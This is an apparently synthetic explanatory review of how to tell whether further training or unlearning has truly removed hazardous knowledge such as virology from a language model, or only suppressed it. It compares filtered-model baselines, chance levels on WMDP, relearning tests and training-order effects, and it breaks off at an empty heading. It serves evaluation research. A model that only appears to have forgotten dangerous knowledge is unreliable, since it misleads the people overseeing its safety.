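# Baselines for genuine ignorance: judging whether continued training has removed a topic from a language model

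## What is being judged, and what would genuine ignorance mean?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from a very large collection of documents. It also learns much of what the documents are about, including things the people who release the model don't want it to know, such as laboratory methods that could help someone build a biological weapon or the contents of a copyrighted book. Retraining the model from scratch without that text would solve the problem, but retraining a large model is too expensive to do every time somebody objects. Machine unlearning is the field that looks for cheaper ways to get the same result from an existing model.

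One of the simplest ways to try to remove a topic from a finished language model is to keep training it. A developer gathers ordinary text, removes everything on the unwanted subject (the target topic) and trains the model further on the rest. Neural networks tend to lose skills that their current training does not exercise, an effect that researchers have studied since the late 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. So there is some reason to hope that the resulting model (the candidate model) will drift towards the state of a model that was never trained on the topic.

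Suppose a released model answers 60 of 100 four-choice virology questions correctly, then only 38 after further training on text without virology. Before reporting that the training is removing the virology, the developer would need to consider several explanations for the drop. The facts may be almost unchanged in the weights (the network's adjustable numbers), although the model has stopped producing them. They may have faded without disappearing. Or the model may have become worse at exams of any kind. Random guessing would give 25 correct answers on average, but a model that had read plenty of general biology and no virology might also score 38. In that case, the 13 correct answers above chance would not be evidence of virology knowledge left to remove.

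In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in an eight-layer network, small enough to inspect. They trained it on passages in English or French, then on English alone. It stopped producing French well before the hundredth step of English-only training. To see whether it could still process French, they compared its internal activations for coherent sentences with those for the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, since a network that has lost a language represents the two alike. For French, these activations started to converge only after about a hundred steps. When the researchers reintroduced French text before then, the model recovered the language immediately, even though it had stopped writing in French. After that point, its ability to relearn French dropped significantly.

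They explain the delay with a parallel experiment on an artificial grammar, in which they withheld some of the rules during further training. Training on the new text steadily discourages the model from using the missing rules in its output, so it soon stops. Nothing in the text discourages it from understanding them, so that ability fades only through accumulated noise in the weight updates. As a result, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is cut to a third, the output takes three times as long to change and the internal representation about nine times as long. The step counts do not carry over to virology, because a language is much bigger than a topic and roughly half of the original passages were French. But the ambiguity does carry over, because a model that produces nothing on a subject can be in very different internal states.

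### Removal, suppression and two other outcomes

Removal means the candidate matches a model that never learned the topic, both in its answers and in how fast it learns the topic afterwards. Suppression means the candidate's answers do not show the knowledge, but the candidate still holds it in a form that a little training brings back. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, uses similar terms to classify methods by their designers' intent. Here the terms describe results, and a method designed to remove knowledge may well only suppress it.

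The best argument for requiring a match in learning speed as well as in answers is an experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until the difference between their output probabilities was close to zero. Anyone judging by answers alone would conclude that the imitator had lost its Korean. Yet when both models were then trained on Korean text, the imitator learned it much faster. A freshly initialised network that had learned to imitate the same outputs learned Korean at nearly the pace of the English-only model, so the imitator's head start must have come from the weights it kept from its bilingual training.

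Real candidates may not fit either word. In partial forgetting, the candidate relearns the topic faster than an ignorant model would, but needs more than a brief reminder. The French model is probably an example some way past its hundredth step. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) place a level of this kind, which they call representation-level attenuation, between behavioural suppression and true forgetting. They conclude that none of the method families in their survey achieves true forgetting, in the strict sense of equivalence to retraining.

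A candidate can also overshoot and become harder to teach than a model that never learned the topic. *UNO* (2025) documents errors in both directions for image generators. The experimenters made each model forget one kind of picture, trained it on that kind again for 50 updates, and compared it with a model retrained without those pictures. Every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten images than the retrained model did on handwritten digits, and more on celebrity faces.

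The digit models that were slow to relearn do not meet the definition of removal, because an ignorant model would have learned faster. Their slowness may also have nothing to do with the topic. In *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), two variants of an unlearning method preserved a language model's existing answers better than a simpler method did, but left it worse at learning a new task, sorting news articles. A candidate that is slow to relearn virology might be slow to learn anything, so a careful evaluator would also test how quickly it learns something unrelated.

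### The counterfactual model

Genuine ignorance is the condition of the model that the same training would have produced without the target topic, equally competent in everything else. If D is the full training data, S is all the text in it on the target topic, and A is the training procedure, including its random choices, then this counterfactual model is A(D \ S), the result of running A on D with S removed. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning as exact when the updated model follows the same probability distribution as the retrained one, and as approximate when a stated distance between the two distributions is within a tolerance. The distance may concern weights or behaviour, but they insist that the comparison is always with retraining.

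They speak of distributions because training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models, so ignorance corresponds to a range of models. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses the same kind of reference and adds that success in a model's outputs does not guarantee that it matches a retrained model internally.

Much depends on what S contains. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two goals that usually share a name. They use "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for undoing a whole concept, which they judge against a model that never trained on any instance of that concept. If a developer removes one virology textbook from the data, the retrained model will still know virology from the others, so when the target is a topic, S has to include every example of it.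 The researchers concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every example, and that some very general abilities have no natural set of examples to list.

In a related objection, Yoon and colleagues argue that whether a ban on bomb-making should cover broadly relevant chemistry is a matter of policy, and they would keep the word "unlearning" for cases where someone has specified the exact data to delete. They seem to object more to the name than to using a retrained model as the baseline. Once a developer has fixed a filter, S is a definite set of documents, and retraining without S is well defined. But a strict filter and a loose one define different ignorant models, which may score differently.

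A model that is ignorant in this sense may still answer some questions on the topic correctly. Yoon and colleagues and Triantafillou and colleagues both point out that a retrained model may get some of the deleted material right through generalisation. An inferable fact is one that a model can work out from the remaining text. Inferable facts can raise the ignorance level (the score of a model that never learned the topic) above the chance level (the expected score of uniform random guessing). A candidate that refuses every question on virology scores lower than the counterfactual model and resembles it less.

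The condition of equal competence keeps the definition from being trivial. A network with random weights has no knowledge of virology, but it also has no knowledge of English and scores at chance on every exam, so a candidate that matched it would be broken. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built the condition into an experiment. They trained small open models, each on a stream of text containing two sets of invented facts, one to forget later and one to keep. Their reference model, which stands for ignorance, was trained on the same stream without the facts to forget. Going back to the starting model would have completely erased the facts to forget, but it would also have erased the facts to keep.

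They measured the damage as negative log-likelihood (NLL), which expresses how unexpected a text is for a model. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on,

NLL = −[ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + ln p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …],

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Researchers often divide the sum by the number of tokens. The unit is the nat, and one nat more on the total means that the model finds the text about 2.7 times less probable. On the facts to keep, the starting model had an NLL of 6.6 nats and the reference model 2.4.

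Methods that simply drive up the NLL on the facts to forget pushed it far beyond the reference model's value, which Yang and Yeung count as distortion, so a higher NLL is not automatically better. They also rebuilt the reference from independent training runs and found that the scores of individual facts shifted by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile. A candidate whose score on one fact differs from one reference's score by half a nat may therefore be as ignorant as that reference.

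A model's general ability also affects its topic score, because one that reads well can rule out absurd options and use knowledge of related subjects. If the reference model is generally weaker than the candidate, its score will tend to be too low, and some of the candidate's general ability will look like remaining knowledge of virology.

Removing S makes the dataset smaller, so "the same training" could mean training on the same number of tokens, which requires some repeated or extra text, or training on the same text minus S, which makes the training shorter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept the number of tokens the same. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data without text about dual-use biology (filtered models) and one on the full data (the unfiltered model), and ran slightly more than one pass over the filtered data so that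 every model trained on 550 billion tokens. In the language experiment of Lee and colleagues, the English-only model trained on one billion tokens and the bilingual model on two billion. Under either choice, the strict counterfactual would also have to receive the candidate's further training.

### Tests and methods that recur

Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Specialists wrote its four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The test is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous material or borders on it, such as the properties of viral vectors, and the writers left out the most sensitive information. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions in the version that *Don't Forget It! Conditional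 Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) used.

An evaluator takes the letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer, and multiple-choice accuracy is the share of correct letters, which would be 25% by chance. Li and colleagues reported that an early unlearning method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions, and they described the result as nearly random. A model that scores nearly at random may still not be nearly ignorant. Yoon and colleagues hold that WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed, since it does not test whether the model is equivalent to a retrained one.

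Multiple-choice options can also contain shortcuts, cues such as answer length that give away the right answer without any knowledge of the topic. Cloze scoring never shows the model the full list of options. The evaluator presents the question with one answer at a time, computes how unexpected each answer is to the model, corrected for length, and counts the least unexpected one as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues kept 1,076 WMDP-Bio questions for cloze scoring and dropped those that make no sense without the full list, such as questions with the option "all of the above".

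In a relearning test, the evaluator trains the candidate on target-topic text and measures how much training it needs to reach a set level of performance, then does the same with a reference model. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes one such score, the Anamnesis Index, which compares the candidate's relearning time with that of a model retrained without the data. A value near 1 is consistent with removal, while a value far below 1 suggests that the candidate still has the knowledge. A value well above 1 would mean that the candidate is harder to teach than the retrained model.

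Two unlearning methods recur in these comparisons, though neither consists of continued training on filtered text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) as training the model to move its internal activations on target-topic text towards a fixed random vector. A second term in the training objective keeps the activations on other text close to their original values.

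*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breaking, which trains small add-on matrices at several layers so that the activations on target-topic text become orthogonal to the original ones. This is meant to scramble the processing of that text. The training also preserves the activations on harmless text.

For a large released model the counterfactual is seldom at hand, and researchers put one of the following in its place.

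| Baseline | What it is |
|---|---|
| Filtered model | A model that trained from scratch on data without the target topic |
| Chance level | The expected score of uniform random guessing |
| Small filtered model | A filtered model with far fewer parameters than the candidate |
| Early checkpoint | A saved copy of a model from an early point in its training |
| Pre-cutoff model | A model whose training text ends before the target topic or event existed |
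| Never-learned facts | Invented or unused facts of the same kind as the target facts, absent from the training of every model in the study |

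## What does a model trained from scratch without the topic show?

Of the baselines in the table, the filtered model comes closest to the counterfactual. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) calls retraining the gold standard. Yoon and colleagues would also accept a proxy for a retrained model if researchers state clearly what the proxy is.

This baseline is useful because it isolates one cause. If two models differ only in whether their training text included virology, any difference in their knowledge of virology must come from that text or from the random seed.

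The comparison only works if the two models match in everything except the topic. Architecture and size are easy to copy. The number of tokens matters because a model trained on less text tends to be weaker at everything. Order matters too, because later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Virology papers near the end of training may therefore affect the model more than the same papers at the start.

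The developer also has to replace the removed documents with other text. Random web pages would leave the reference model with less science in its training data, while harmless biology would keep it competent in subjects related to virology. Neither model would be trained on virology, but the second would probably do better on questions that can be partly answered with general biology.

### The design and cost of Deep Ignorance

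*Deep Ignorance* shows in detail how to build such a reference. O'Brien and colleagues copied the 6.9-billion-parameter design of Pythia, an earlier family of open models. They first trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of English web pages, roughly 410 million documents. They then trained it on another 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase, restarting the learning rate and raising the share of high-quality text. Half of the annealing text was new web pages, and most of the rest was academic papers, instructions with answers, and Wikipedia. The researchers used more science than a comparable mixture had, so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for the filtering to make a measurable difference. The 2026 conference version keeps this design.

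To build the filter, a large language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the target topic, and checks narrowed these to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A document with two or more of these terms counted as suspect. The strong filter removed every suspect document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the annealing phase.

The weak filter worked the same way in the main phase but was more selective during annealing, when the researchers ran a small classifier on the suspect documents and removed only those it labelled as on the topic. These made up 4.96% of the annealing documents. The researchers replaced them with suspect documents that had passed the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

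In their project summary, O'Brien and colleagues report that the models had identical parameter counts and hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), and argue that this lets them make causal claims about the filtering. That seems right for large differences in biology, but the models' scores also differ elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad exam, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the weakly filtered model scored 54.1% and the unfiltered one 47.1%.

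A seven-point gain at predicting last words has no obvious connection with virology. The replacement documents or ordinary variation between training runs may have caused it, and one model per filter is not enough to tell which. An evaluator who found a seven-point gap between a candidate and this reference on another test would face the same uncertainty.

One training run used 128 high-end processors for about five days, or roughly 15,600 processor-hours. The compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. Computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a reference for a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about a hundred times as much computation.

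O'Brien and colleagues released their models and suggest using them as a test-bed for unlearning. An evaluator could train their unfiltered model further on text without the topic, give a filtered model the same further training, and compare the two without having to pretrain a model. This would be a good comparison for candidates made from that unfiltered model. But the filtered models differ in architecture, data and general ability from candidates made from other developers' models, and O'Brien and colleagues say their filtered models are less capable than other open models of similar size.

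### Leaks and wrong labels

A filtered model can still learn about the topic from documents its filter misses. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those on the target topic (its recall). Of the documents it flagged, 58% were on the topic (its precision) when the test set was mostly scientific text, and 44% were when the set also included web pages.

The training collection is so large that, if one web document in a thousand were on the topic, a filter with 98% recall would still let through about 8,000 of them. Recall on the real web could also be lower than on the test set, because the expert-labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that relevant knowledge can appear in other forms. They tried to compensate by adding versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, along with web pages that a language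 model had labelled.

The low precision also means that the strong filter must have removed a good deal of harmless biology, since the blocklist contains "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and the names of routine laboratory supplies.

These two faults bias the comparison in opposite directions. When the filter misses some of the topic, the reference model learns it and the ignorance level is too high, so a candidate that still has some of the knowledge can match the reference and pass. When the filter removes too much, the reference model is weak in neighbouring subjects and the ignorance level is too low, so a candidate that has lost the topic may appear to remember it.

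In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how a model is affected when some text on the target topic leaks past the filter. They trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target topic, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the models' loss on Spanish (the average NLL per token) dropped quickly once a small share of the Spanish text slipped through.

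Their alternative, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the topic. Text labeled as being about the topic can change only the reserved part, which the researchers set to zero when training ends. Unlabeled text about the topic can change any part of the network, but in practice it mostly changed the reserved part too.

The remaining leak can be measured by how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In one run, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens had the same effect as 965,000 tokens would have had on an ordinary model, a leak of less than 1%. For a filtered model the leak is 100% by definition, because nothing prevents it from learning what the filter missed.

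They also tried to keep biology out of a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using one topic label per article. A weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter also removed those labelled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. The strictly filtered model had a higher loss on biology, which suggests that the weakly filtered model had learned some biology from articles with the other labels. The strictly filtered model also did worse on those other subjects, as expected.

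Selective gradient masking might provide a good reference when labels are poor. In the Spanish experiment, where the true labels were known, the masked model came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data. On Wikipedia, masking produced a higher biology loss than either filter. There was no perfectly filtered Wikipedia to compare with, so the higher loss could mean that the masked model was closer to real ignorance, or that its loss was higher than real ignorance would produce. Masking also slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5%, so the masked model was a little weaker overall.

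Much of what a filter misses is in documents about something else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. To filter out medicine, they trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed either whole documents or only the medical tokens within them. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the computation to match the document-filtered model's loss on medical text, and less than 1/7,000 to match the token-filtered model's.

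These figures probably overstate the practical difference because token filtering acts directly on the loss used in the comparison. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this bias for one version of their method. Even so, a reference model trained on filtered documents may contain considerably more knowledge of the topic than the minimum achievable with the same collection.

Whether leaks in the filter are a fault depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer comparing continued training with retraining on the same filtered documents should use a reference model trained on those documents, including any virology the filter missed. If the developer wants to know whether the model is ignorant of virology, the leaks are a problem, and a more strictly filtered model is a better reference.

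A filter cannot remove every fact a model could infer without also removing the rest of biology. When the aim is to remove the influence of deleted material, Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend separate tests for capabilities that a model could derive from that material. For a topic like virology, evaluators would need to run these tests on the reference model too.

### Models with the same data and different histories

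Even with perfect labels, a model's behaviour would still depend on the order of its training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use a form of approximate unlearning that they call retrain equivalence. It requires the average squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set to be within a tolerance ε.

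Modern language models are trained in stages, for example on web text, then instructions, then examples of refusing dangerous requests. Two models can go through the same stages in different orders and end up with different weights. If the target is a single model retrained without the topic, an unlearning method that ignores the order of the stages has to make both models match it.

Yu and colleagues prove that one common method cannot do this in a simplified setting, linear regression with more parameters than it needs. The method is gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that makes the model worse on the examples to forget. Write Δ₀ for the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning and Δₜ for the difference after t steps. Each update depends partly on the current weights and partly on the answers in the examples. The answers are the same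 for both models, so their contribution cancels when one subtracts one model from the other. What remains is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

Here I is the identity matrix, X holds the inputs of the k examples to forget, and η is the step size. Each step multiplies the difference between the models by more than one in the directions these inputs span and leaves it unchanged in all others. If the models start 0.1 apart in some direction and each step multiplies that by 1.1, they are 11.7 apart after fifty steps.

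If two models each have an average squared difference of at most ε from the retrained model, their average squared difference from each other is at most 4ε. Under gradient ascent, the difference between the two models eventually exceeds 4ε for any choice of ε, so at least one of them must differ from the retrained model by more than ε.

Because language models are not linear regressions, the researchers also experimented on five open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets: general instructions, invented facts about authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, which differed only in when they were trained on the refusals. Then they tried to make every version unlearn the refusals, using gradient ascent and two related methods.

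The versions diverged within a few steps. For some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between versions. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were hardest to unlearn when they came last. With gradient ascent on the smallest Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 7.9 when the refusals came first and by 0.2 when they came last.

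In a smaller test, they trained a model on two wordings of the same unsafe answers and then made it unlearn one of them. The other wording also became unlikely under two of the six training orders but survived under the remaining four. So the same unlearning method can look deep or superficial depending on the model's training history, which the evaluator may not know.

The experiments did not include a model retrained from scratch, so they show that training history matters but not how close any version came to genuine ignorance. They also studied refusals, which are a habit of response, and removing a large body of facts may work differently.

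Yu and colleagues limit their claim to methods that use only gradients from the material to forget. They exclude methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for unlearning during the original training, and certified procedures that assume more access to the model or data. Continued training on filtered text learns from retained data, so the claim does not cover it.

In the same linear setting, each step of ordinary training on retained data multiplies the difference by (I − M), with M now built from the retained examples. If the steps are small enough, this shrinks the difference in the directions the retained data cover and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. This suggests that two candidates with different histories would not move further apart, but traces of their histories could survive in parts of the model that the filtered text does not exercise. Any leftover virology would probably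 be in those parts too.

A retrained model therefore still makes sense as a reference for continued training, but it should go through the same stages as the candidate, in the same order, with the topic missing from all of them, and then receive the same further training. Outsiders often do not know the order of a released model's training stages. In that case, the best option in principle is to train references with several plausible orders and treat the spread of their scores as part of the range of ignorance. Few evaluators will do this if each reference costs as much to train as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

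Conversely, different datasets can produce the same model. Radić and colleagues give the example of a learner that looks at positive examples along a line and stores only the leftmost. It stores 3 whether the examples are at 3 and 5 or at 3 and 9. If someone then asks to delete the example at 3, retraining gives 5 in the first case and 9 in the second, and no one can tell from the stored model which is right.

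They prove that this problem affects several standard learning methods whenever the unlearning procedure sees only the trained model and the examples to delete. An evaluator therefore has no general way to calculate the ignorance level from a candidate model and a set of virology papers. A model's knowledge without those papers would depend on all its other training data, so someone has to train a model on the remaining data, or the evaluator has to accept a substitute.

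### References that start from a pretrained checkpoint

The usual way to save money is to start from a pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, leaving out the material to forget. This works well for TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, which a model learns during fine-tuning. Because these authors do not exist outside the benchmark, a reference model fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint without some of them has had no training on the missing authors. It still has everything the checkpoint learned in pretraining.

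The method fails when the topic is virology instead of the fictitious authors. The checkpoint was pretrained on virology text, so the reference has much of the knowledge that the candidate is supposed to have lost. A close match between the two could mean that both still contain that knowledge.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, found signs of this problem in image classifiers. They fine-tuned a vision model on ten classes of pictures after it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large photograph collection. For their "Retrain" baseline, they started again from the pretrained model and left one class out of the fine-tuning. When they left out birds, the retrained model classified no bird pictures correctly.

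The researchers then tried to restore the missing class. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activations into many separate features, to find the features most specific to birds. For each feature, they took the difference between the original model, which could recognise birds, and the retrained one, and added ten times that difference to the retrained model's activations. Accuracy on birds rose from zero to between 96% and nearly 100%, depending on the layer. In a second dataset, where the missing class was petrol pumps, accuracy rose to 43% at the first layer they tested and 99% at the last.

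Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining survive this kind of retraining, which is very plausible because ImageNet-21K contains many birds. But the test transplants features from a model that can recognise birds into the retrained model, and amplifies them. Retraining on the nine other classes also included no pictures labelled as birds, so the near-perfect accuracy is surprising and suggests that the transplanted features account for much of it.

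A model trained from scratch without birds would have shown how much accuracy the transplant creates by itself, but the study has no such control. Accuracy stayed at zero after the transplant for a method that resets some of the layers. That could be because the method deleted the knowledge, as the researchers believe, or because the reset layers could no longer use the transplanted features. The study's result is a good reason to distrust references that start from a checkpoint, but it is not evidence against training from scratch, which the researchers say guarantees complete removal.

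References derived from a checkpoint also complicate comparisons of internal activations. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) evaluated 234 unlearned models that handle both images and text in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They trained their reference only on the retained material, using low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its existing weights unchanged. Among the unlearned models that still worked properly, 78% moved closer to the reference in their scores, but 94% moved further from it in their activations.

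A reference that keeps its pretrained weights may have stayed close to the original model, in which case almost any unlearning would increase a model's distance from the reference. The second figure therefore may not mean that unlearning damaged the models or merely hid the knowledge. A candidate whose activations closely match such a reference may have changed very little.

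## Does a model that never learned the topic score at chance?

Whether a model that never learned a topic scores at chance depends on the format of the test. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored about 40% on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio and close to 25% on the cloze version. Many evaluators treat 25% on a four-choice test as the score of a model that knows nothing about the topic, because producing a filtered model takes a full training run, while the chance level requires none.

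### Shortcuts in WMDP-Bio

Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. This is probably because question writers add qualifications to the correct option to make it strictly true, and write the wrong ones less carefully.

To find questions with such cues, O'Brien and colleagues showed three large language models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right answer 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. A model could also do well by having memorised the benchmark, WMDP, so they included Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP was released. It scored highest of the three, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

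All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81%. Three models guessing at random would all have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues treat the 405 as shortcut questions and call the remaining 868 robust.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% | 24.44% |
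| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% | 26.77% |

(The paper's tables differ slightly for the same model. Another one gives the strongly filtered model 35.37% on the robust questions.)

The label "shortcut" is a little misleading, because the three models used to pick out these questions had learned plenty of virology. One of the questions is about what the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does in influenza viruses. Only one option describes copying an RNA genome, and a reader who knows some virology can recognise it as true without seeing the question.

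The unfiltered model beat the strongly filtered one by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by 8.5 points on the robust questions. If the shortcut questions needed only exam technique, the two models should have scored about the same on them. Dropping the shortcut questions therefore removes some evidence of knowledge along with the cues.

### Measuring from the ignorance level

Evaluators often express what a model still knows as a share of the original model's margin over chance. For the strongly filtered model on all questions, this gives

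(39.91 − 25) / (52.79 − 25) = 14.91 / 27.79 ≈ 0.54.

By this measure, the model has kept 54% of the unfiltered model's knowledge of a topic that the researchers withheld from its training.

The mistake is in an assumption about guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and gets a share g of the others right without knowing the topic. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to k = (a − g) / (1 − g). Dividing the candidate's k by the original model's k cancels the term 1 − g and leaves

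remaining share = (c − g) / (u − g),

where c is the candidate's accuracy and u is the accuracy of the original model. Setting g to 25% assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses uniformly. On a test with shortcuts it does better than that, so g should be the ignorance level, estimated from a reference model.

A hypothetical candidate, made by training the unfiltered model further, scores 43% on all questions. With chance as the baseline, it keeps 65% of the original knowledge. It keeps 24% with the strongly filtered model as the baseline, and 16% with the weakly filtered model. A developer who used chance would think that the training had removed only about a third of the knowledge, when it had probably removed three quarters or more.

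The corrected figure is less precise, however, and is only a rough estimate. The candidate scores just 3.1 points above the strongly filtered model. With 1,273 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so sampling error alone could produce a gap of that size. The formula also assumes that shortcuts are equally common among questions a model can answer from what it learned and questions it can't, but the polymerase example suggests otherwise.

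### Why the filtered models beat chance

Dropping the shortcut questions hardly changes the result. On the robust questions, the strongly filtered model scores 34.68% and the unfiltered model scores 43.20%. Chance is 25%, so the filtered model still has 53% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Remaining shortcuts, inferable facts and text the filter missed could each explain why it scores above chance.

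Some shortcuts could remain, because O'Brien and colleagues dropped a question only if all three models got it right. Llama 3.3 answered about 696 questions correctly without seeing them. Subtracting the 405 dropped questions leaves 291 of the 868 robust questions, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. Llama 3.3 did nearly as well on the robust questions without reading them as the strongly filtered model did with the full text, although its knowledge of virology may have helped.

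The filtered models were also trained on a good deal of general biology, and some questions may require little else to answer. *SHRED* (2026) questions the assumption that a model would score 25% on WMDP if the benchmark's accompanying collection of hazardous papers were removed from its training data. The researchers checked whether any long word from each question's correct answer appeared in the collection. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, though many matches were coincidental. They conclude that a substantial fraction of WMDP depends on knowledge from elsewhere. This is weak evidence for biology, since the presence or absence of a word doesn't show whether a paper contains the answer.

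A more direct approach is to read the questions. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters went through 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge should still answer those 20 as well as before. The original model, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the test as a whole, so the expected score after perfect removal is

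(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

If Gemma could answer all 20, the figure would be about 37%. This correction clearly improves on 25%, but it still assumes uniform guessing on the other 108 questions, so it is probably too low if they contain shortcuts.

Leakage through the filter looks like the weakest of the three explanations. O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered models with different combinations of strict and loose filtering. Their scores on the robust questions ranged only from 34.0% to 36.8%, and looser filtering did not tend to raise them. However, all four filters began with the same blocklist, so any document it missed could have reached every model. Testing the filtered models on the answer options without the questions would help separate shortcuts from the other two explanations.

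The cloze results are also evidence against leakage. The four filtered models scored between 24.4% and 26.8%, all within sampling error of chance (25%). In this format a model cannot compare the options or rule out one that stands out. Without those aids, the filtered models seem to have almost no basis for choosing the right answer.

Cloze scoring also misses a lot of knowledge, so evaluators can't safely switch to it and keep using 25%. The unfiltered model scored only 36.34%, and Gemma-3 4B, which beat it by eight points on the full multiple-choice test, scored 36.15%. A candidate that had kept a fair amount of virology could easily score near 25%. Ignorant models also might not score 25% on another cloze test, since the wrong answers might be more natural English than the right ones.

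O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether the gap between their models arose because the filter removed biology exams, which would have left the filtered models with less practice at multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weakly filtered model from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap stayed just under ten points, so lack of practice does not explain it.

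The ignorance level rose by two points even though the extra training contained no known virology. If a candidate's further training includes exam-style text, the reference model should receive the same text.

### Scores below the ignorance level

A model that never learned the topic scores about 40% on the full multiple-choice WMDP test because it uses cues and general biology. A candidate at 25% does worse than ignorance would predict because it fails to use them. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) follows the usual convention that a lower WMDP score indicates stronger unlearning, which ranks the candidate at 25% above one at 40%.

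Circuit breaking seems to push a model's multiple-choice score below that of a model that never trained on the topic. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model, which then scored lower than the filtered models on the robust multiple-choice questions, although the filtered models scored slightly lower on cloze. Ranking the methods by multiple-choice accuracy alone would therefore place circuit breaking ahead of never having trained on the topic.

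A second test suggests what the low score means. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, as expected of models that don't know the subject but can read. The circuit-broken models did not do well, and a lack of facts alone cannot explain this, because the passages contained the answers.

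A score near chance does not show that the knowledge has gone, either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that two unlearned versions of Zephyr scored near chance, then regained 27 and 28 percentage points after relearning.

### Chance in published measures

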